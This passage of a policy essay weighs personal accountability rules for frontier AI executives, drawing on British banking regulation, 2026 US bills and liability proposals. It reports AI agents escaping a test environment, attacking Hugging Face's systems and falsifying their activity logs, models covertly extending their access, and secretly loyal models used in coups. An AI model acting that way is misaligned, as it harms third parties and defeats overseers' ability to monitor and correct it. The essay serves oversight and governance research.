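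The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to keep a "Responsible Scaling Officer" responsible for this safety policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Staff can also report to at least one executive who is not the officer's subordinate, and a complaint about the officer must reach a board member. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead when it rests partly on how much the company adds to existing risk.

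The officer's written remit has narrowed. The 2025 version, which METR quotes, made the officer "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", mainly through the policy. The July 2026 version makes the officer responsible for implementing the policy. The newer duty is easier to check, but an officer could fulfil it completely while the risk grew. No outside body approves the appointment, and the policy sets no penalty for the officer.

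Such promises can become legally binding. In California, a large developer must by law follow its own published framework, so a company whose framework promised an accountable officer could be fined up to $1 million if it left the post empty. The company could also avoid breaking the law by deleting the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

### The proposals of 2026

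In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the AI policy publication Transformer (2026) counted three major proposals in the US Congress. None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a revised version of a bill that she introduced with Jay Obernolte. The earlier version provided for transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits.
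- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

The reported provisions place these duties on companies. Schiff's bill includes a form of prior approval, but the regulator would approve a model, whereas under the SM&CR British regulators approve the person who will run part of a bank.

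In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law that would require each covered developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. The law would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100 million on training in the past year.

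The blueprint also borrows from banking supervision. A standing government team would examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve's resident teams examine the largest American banks. Other officials would test the models. ARI wants both because each can find problems the other misses. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has not responded, and an examination can show that the company never ran its own tests.

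But the blueprint doesn't describe any penalty for the named officer or any process for approving the appointment. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, on a timetable that ARI adapts from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify those quarterly reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The blueprint includes penalties for knowingly false statements, but doesn't require any executive to certify the developer's reports.

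The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wants developers to be strictly liable for catastrophes, meaning victims would not have to prove negligence. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that Tsalidis drafted for state legislatures, would apply this standard to harms such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. It would also bar developers from arguing in their defence that the model had acted autonomously.

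The bill is aimed mainly at companies, but it may also cover individuals. It defines a developer to include any person who controls one "through day-to-day managerial authority" over training, evaluating or releasing models. It exempts passive investors, as well as individual board members without that authority, which suggests that an individual who has it could be liable. If a court read the definition that way, a chief executive who took those decisions could owe victims all their damages, with no defence of having taken reasonable steps. Sparing executives would require explicit wording. Such liability would be much harsher than the SM&CR and closer to what John Kay wanted for bankers.

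In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) argues that damages are not enough because they only move money and don't condemn what a company did. His main example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not sue, and formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Two lawyers Slabe cites concluded that the new state laws arguably didn't even require the incident to be reported.

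He proposes a crime with two elements and a defence:

1. An AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The prosecution would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The accused company developed and deployed the system. Using it internally would count as deployment.
3. The company escapes conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

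Slabe takes this structure from a 2023 British law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The company bears the burden of proof because it has the evidence. Parliament enacted the same kind of reversal of the burden of proof for senior bankers in 2013, but the government abandoned it before it took effect. Placing this burden on a company raises fewer objections than placing it on a person, because a company cannot be imprisoned.

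The offence would apply only to the company, but Slabe cites American precedents for convicting executives too. In the *Dotterweich* case of 1943 and the *Park* case of 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers whose staff had broken the law. Prosecutors did not have to show that the officers had taken part in the violation or known about it, though an officer could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it. Park, who ran a supermarket chain that stored food in a rat-infested warehouse, was fined $250. These cases arose under food and drug law, so Congress would have to pass a new law to apply the principle to AI.

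No published proposal appears to borrow the UK senior managers model expressly for AI developers. ARI's blueprint comes closest, combining a named officer with bank-style supervision based on the Federal Reserve's, but it omits the UK model's regulatory approval, duty to take reasonable steps and personal sanctions.

### AI inside British financial firms

The SM&CR already applies when a bank or insurer uses AI. If a lending model's decisions break the rules, the executive responsible for lending is accountable just as if staff had made them. The head of operations is usually responsible for the technology, and the chief risk officer for the controls around it. Since May 2024, the PRA has expected banks that calculate capital with their own models to give a senior manager overall responsibility for the risk of errors in models, including AI models.

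In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked whether they should create a separate responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought it would not help, because firms use AI in many departments and the executive who runs each department is already accountable for its use there. The regulators summarised these views in October 2023 without proposing any policy, and they have not created a separate responsibility. If they had, the head of lending could blame a "head of AI" for a bad lending model.

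Respondents did ask for guidance on what "reasonable steps" means when a manager relies on AI, and lawyers who advise financial firms still complain that the meaning is unclear. A head of trading can ask a trader to explain a profit and check the answer against the trades. It is harder to say what a head of lending should do about a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect, or which a supplier updates every few weeks. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI.

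In the same month, the FCA began the Mills Review of how AI could change retail financial services over the long term. The review, led by senior FCA official Sheldon Mills, invited views on whether existing rules, including the SM&CR, would still work as AI systems took more decisions with less human involvement. Mills was to report to the FCA's board in the summer.

Executives at a company that trains AI models have no duty under the SM&CR unless the company is a regulated financial firm. A bank executive who buys a model does have a duty to question its developer, much as Carlos Abarca should have questioned TSB's supplier.

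### Managers of online services

The Online Safety Act 2023 shows that Britain is willing to impose personal liability on managers at technology companies. It covers search engines, social networks and other services on which users share content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Managers can commit an offence under the Act in two main ways.

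The first applies when Ofcom demands information from a company. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure it complies. If the company commits an offence by ignoring the demand or giving false answers, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the offence is also guilty.

Managers can also be liable if their company disobeys an order from Ofcom to fix a breach of certain duties to children. Once Ofcom has found a breach and issued the order, the company commits a crime if it disobeys without a reasonable excuse, and so does any executive who agreed to the disobedience or whose neglect caused it. Backbench MPs had wanted managers to face prison for the original breach, but the government would accept only the narrower offence. The most serious of these crimes carry up to two years in prison.

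Both offences are more limited than the SM&CR's duty of responsibility. Ofcom does not vet the manager, and the company doesn't have to name anyone until Ofcom asks for information. A manager is not liable merely because the service harmed someone. But the manager knows much more precisely what to do, because Ofcom has already sent the company a specific demand or order. This removes much of the doubt that banks using AI have about what counts as reasonable steps.

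The act already covers some AI products. Ofcom told developers in November 2024 that these include chatbots that search the web or let users share the content they generate. But the act's duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, and don't require a developer to secure a model against theft or to test whether it could escape human control.

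## Whether personal accountability would work at frontier AI developers

Rules like Britain's SM&CR would probably make executives at AI developers pay closer attention to what their staff and AI systems are doing. The rules would do much less to stop an executive who wanted to misuse the company's models. They also depend on features of banking that AI developers mostly lack, such as a licence that a regulator can withdraw.

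### Hidden misconduct, neglect and abuse of power

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a rogue trader is an employee or AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that acts without authority and hides it from management. An employee might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and pass them to a foreign government. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats AI models as potential insiders because they may pursue goals that their organisation did not intend. Researchers have already seen models covertly try to extend their own access.

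The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 fit this description. Slabe cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, add that agents falsified their own activity logs. Engineers at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Société Générale's control staff similarly kept noticing Jérôme Kerviel's anomalies one at a time without recognising their significance.

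A rogue insider at an AI developer could do more lasting damage than Kerviel did. Société Générale absorbed its loss, but a developer can't recall weights once someone has copied them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the thief can then train away the model's safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of an AI insider that works 100 times faster than a person and may take irreversible actions.

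Executives who neglect controls are a separate danger, which Britain's regime was designed to address. Punishing neglect also reduces hidden misconduct, because it gives supervisors a reason to look for wrongdoing. Regulators have to rely on this indirect effect with AI agents, because they cannot count on legal penalties to deter a model as the fear of prison may deter a trader.

Making a senior executive responsible for supervising everyone else does little good in the worst case, where the executive is the danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have traditionally needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader with AI systems that obey only him would need far fewer of them. The head of an AI project could also train models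 to be secretly loyal to him, so that they passed every security test and acted only after an army or a government had installed them. Or he could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

### When care pays

For a self-interested executive, taking care is worthwhile if:

fall in the risk of failure × chance of a sanction after a failure × what the sanction would cost her > cost of care

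Suppose supervising AI agents properly costs an executive £200,000 a year in time and lost bonus, and cuts the yearly risk of a serious failure from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. She would pay £10 million to avoid being sanctioned for a failure, counting the damage to her career. If a sanction always follows a failure, care saves her 0.02 × £10 million, or £200,000 a year, so she just breaks even. If the chance of a sanction is 10 per cent, care saves her only £20,000 a year, and the sanction would have to be ten times as severe for her to break even. Fewer than 10 per cent of the FCA's closed investigations into senior managers had ended in a penalty by 2024, so a 10 per cent chance isn't pessimistic by British standards.

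This calculation assumes that a careful executive is as likely to be punished after a failure as a careless one. Under the British rules, she should escape punishment if she took reasonable steps. Taking care would then remove her entire expected penalty, which at a 10 per cent chance of sanction is 0.04 × 0.1 × £10 million, or £40,000. But merely appearing careful to a regulator would save her the same amount. If a convincing file of minutes and consultants' reports costs £10,000, buying it leaves her £30,000 better off, while actually taking care leaves her £160,000 worse off.

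However, executives mostly pay for controls with the company's money. If the executive personally pays only £15,000 of the £200,000, taking care is worthwhile for her even at the original calculation's 10 per cent chance of sanction. At an AI developer, her largest personal cost may come from delay, because her shares could lose value if the company holds back a model while its competitors release theirs.

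The condition is far from met when the harm is huge and irreversible. If a failure would cost the public £50 billion, cutting its annual probability by two percentage points is worth £1 billion a year. An executive certain to face a £10 million sanction after such a failure has reason to spend only £200,000 of her own money on that reduction. The strict liability that the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes for developers would put more money at stake, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Regulators can punish one bank's managers after a trading loss and hope that other banks learn from it, but that approach is no use if the first failure does the irreversible harm.

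Sanctions also deter an executive less if success would put him beyond the law. If he thinks an attempt to seize power has a 50% chance of working, a life sentence that is certain to follow failure threatens him only half the time, because if he succeeds he may control the prosecutors. Better models would improve his odds and weaken the deterrent further. To have much effect, penalties would have to apply to earlier steps, such as giving himself secret access to a model, while someone could still enforce them.

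### What the British regime relies on

The SM&CR works within a larger system of banking supervision, most of which AI developers don't have:

| In British banking | At frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A bank needs a licence, which the regulators can withdraw | No general licence to train a model or use it internally |
| Regulators approve the most senior managers | Boards and founders choose them |
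| Supervisors watch large banks continuously and can order changes | Some companies are admitting outside evaluators, who can't order anything |
| Detailed rules define a breach | Developers largely write their own safety frameworks |
| A ban can end a career in finance | No regulator can impose an industry-wide ban, and founders may not need another job |

American officials have some informal power over releases. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria. The heads of the leading companies want a more formal system, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight,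 modelled on FINRA. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

A power to block releases would come too late for some risks. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, the company's staff and agents can use abilities that nobody outside has tested. Banking regulators can intervene at any time, because a bank's licence covers everything it does.

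Approving executives would also be less effective at a company its founders control. Anthropic's plan for going public includes a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them.

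A regulator that barred one of these founders from management would therefore leave him with a say over the controlling vote. British supervisors deal with this problem at banks by vetting large shareholders as well as managers, and an AI regime would need to do the same. Anthropic's arrangement offers some protection against a single ambitious founder, because most of the founders must agree on how to cast the vote. If they can't agree, it is divided in the same way as the public shareholders' votes.

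Supervision has changed most in 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and both have since made such arrangements. Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. As far as they could see, no developer had said who outside the company could stop anything.

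Evaluators would still help an accountability regime, because they could provide evidence of what a named executive knew and did. An executive who knows that an outsider reads the monitoring logs also has a good reason to read them first. But someone else would need the power and the will to act on that evidence. FINMA had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

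Detailed rules matter because Britain's duty of responsibility applies only once the firm has broken a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, found that they explained in much more detail how federal rules would override state ones than how a model's risks would be measured, where the thresholds would lie or who would carry out the assessments. Most of what the system would need in order to work had not yet been built.

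RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes in industries from nuclear power to payment cards. It found that a regime needs a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement, and that gaps in security were more frequent where one of these was weak. The regime for chemical plants lost its legal authority in 2023, after which the responsible agency could no longer enforce it. The researchers lacked the data to say which regime produced the best security, so these four elements are a sensible minimum but don't guarantee success.

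A ban might work better on employees than on founders. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a law covering all of them could exclude a head of security from most comparable jobs. He might still move abroad or to a smaller company. Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4 per cent of the company. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. Even after the founders give away the 80 per cent they have pledged, each one's share of that money alone would exceed $300 million, so the £10 million sanction in the earlier example would make little difference to them.

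### A draft allocation of responsibilities

An AI version of the British regime could start with five responsibilities:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | Evidence of reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Head of security | Counts of people with each level of access; two people's approval for every copy; results of break-in tests that simulate a corrupt employee |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Head of research | A written safety argument before use began; a list of uses and permissions; the number of staff who can use versions with fewer safeguards |
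| Authority to halt training | Chief risk officer | Conditions for a halt, written in advance; a dated drill that an outsider watched; the name of anyone who overrode a halt, with reasons |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Head of operations | A register of agents; the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors caught; the time from each alert to a decision |
| Whistleblowing | A non-executive director | The number of reports, how quickly the company answered them and what it changed; checks that nobody suffered for reporting |

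The chief executive would be responsible overall, and in particular for giving these five people enough staff, money and authority. The head of research should be responsible for internal use of the models because they decide who uses them and for what, much as a bank's head of markets is responsible for its traders. Someone else should have the power to halt training, since the head of research would be stopping their own work.

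Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting many of these items, although they were writing for companies preparing risk reports and not considering personal liability. They would give regulators the details of defences against employees in confidence, because publishing them could help a thief. The register of agents comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues. Every agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what the agent did, for the same reason that a bank doesn't let traders settle their own trades.

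A regulator could use the figures to check whether monitoring was real. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitoring software wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 1,000 false alarms a day. If one person can properly examine 100 a day, the company needs ten reviewers for the false alarms alone. An executive who employed two would find it hard to argue that she had taken reasonable steps. ARI proposes a similar test, based on whether a human supervisor can still assess AI output given its volume and speed.

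The head of operations should also order a search of old logs when a new kind of failure comes to light. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It had not noticed the first three when they happened. If OpenAI had allocated responsibility this way, investigators could have asked one person to explain who learned of the unauthorised traffic in May, whom they told, and why it took until July to understand it.

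A halt button needs its own kind of evidence, since a company may go for years without using one. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard an authority to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. They also caution against using the number of halts as a score, since frequent halts could mean either vigilant supervision or bad controls earlier in the process. They would rather know how many decisions changed after someone objected.

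### Whether the regime is worth copying

The best argument for copying Britain's regime is that it would cost little. Much of the criticism there was about certifying staff below senior level, which an AI law could leave out. If the law covered ten companies and a dozen executives at each, it would apply to 120 people. Each company would have to write down who is responsible for what, which a well-run company should already know.

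Clear responsibilities would also outlast changes in technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the companies at the frontier because rules tied to a model's properties, such as the computing power used to train it, quickly go out of date. Some of a developer's risks, such as sabotage by an insider, don't depend on any particular model's properties. A duty to monitor AI agents would still make sense if companies trained them differently.

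Regulators could use the duties before anyone suffered harm. They could ask the head of security for the results of the latest break-in tests and demand improvements, or punish a breach of duty that had caused no damage. Under Slabe's proposed criminal offence, prosecutors would have to wait for serious harm. The ability to act earlier is the strongest reason to prefer personal duties to liability alone where the damage might be irreversible.

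British and Australian executives say that personal accountability rules made them more careful, but nobody has shown that the rules prevented failures. Supporters sometimes overstate the evidence. For example, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026), a guide for practitioners, calls the SM&CR a "proven precedent" for holding senior people responsible for cyber security.

Critics could object that a company would pick a scapegoat. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* observes that a growing number of compliance and risk leaders are being named the owners of AI without having applied for the job. A head of safety might be blamed for a release that the founders had insisted on. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by assigning duties only to people with the power to carry them out, and by holding the chief executive responsible for any decision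 to override them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the record should name anyone who overrides a warning. A complex failure may still have no single culprit, and punishing one person for it would be unfair and teach the company little.

Defensive paperwork is a more serious objection, as the example of the £10,000 file showed. Regulators could ask for evidence that is harder to fake than minutes and policies, such as the results of a break-in test run by outsiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written record of every important decision, though three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have a stake in the idea. They concede that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. An AI executive might avoid running a test in case it found a problem, so the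 rules would have to specify a minimum set of tests.

The effect on recruitment is harder to predict. Most British and Australian firms reported little difficulty filling senior jobs under their accountability regimes, but experts in securing or monitoring frontier models are scarcer than bankers and can find well-paid work that carries no personal liability. A defence for people who took reasonable steps would reassure some of them. A company could also pay more for the named posts, which it could easily afford.

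Unclear standards would be the biggest problem at first. There are so few frontier developers that a tribunal could compare an executive with hardly anyone in the same job, and if all the developers monitor their agents badly, bad monitoring may look reasonable. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that governments can write standards fast enough. He proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition between certifiers might keep standards current, but the legal protection would remove one of the developers' reasons to take care.

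Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by starting with duties that don't depend on unsettled science. Experts disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. They can agree much more easily on whether a company knows who has access to the model's weights, or whether anyone read last week's alerts. Barings, Société Générale and UBS also had failures in controlling access and reviewing alerts.

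### When the executive is the danger

Seizing power is already a crime with the heaviest penalties, so adding a fine or a ban would achieve almost nothing. An accountability regime could do more by making the preparations difficult to hide and unlawful in themselves. The chief executive would need to be subject to controls that he could not switch off:

- Two people must approve any copying of weights, any change to whom a model obeys, and any access to a version without safeguards, including access for the chief executive.
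- The heads of security, risk and monitoring report to someone outside the company as well as to the chief executive, who can't dismiss them alone.
- The company sends activity logs to an outside body as they are created, so that nobody inside can rewrite them.
- Outsiders test models for hidden loyalties before the company uses them for important work.

Dual authorisation works only if the two people are independent. If each would wrongly approve a dangerous request 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve it 1 per cent of the time. If the chief executive chose both for their loyalty, they will tend to approve the same requests, and the second signature adds little. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge an outside supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension, and the same questions apply to the two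 approvers.

A duty to report to outsiders may be the easiest part of personal accountability to enforce. British regulators succeeded against Achilles Macris and Jes Staley by comparing what the men knew with what the regulators had been told. An AI executive who kept a training run out of the logs would leave the same sort of evidence, and regulators could sanction the executive for that without proving what he or she meant to do with the model.

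Someone must then be able to intervene quickly. ARI would allow senior federal officials to immediately halt a company's development or internal use of a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI would also protect whistleblowers by law. But as AI systems replace staff, fewer people will be able to notice a plot, refuse to help or report it. A company would therefore need to keep some humans in the most sensitive jobs, even if a model could do them more cheaply.

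Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing frontier systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has a monopoly on their abilities. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would limit what an executive could do with his company's models even if he evaded every internal control. The trade-off is weaker security, because each additional party with access is another place from which the models could be stolen.

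Officials could be part of the plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about political and military leaders as much as about the heads of AI companies, and a president who wanted loyal AI systems might welcome an executive willing to build them. A reporting line that ends with a single official would be useless if that official were involved. The heads of security and monitoring would need the right to go to a court or a legislative committee as well as to the regulator.
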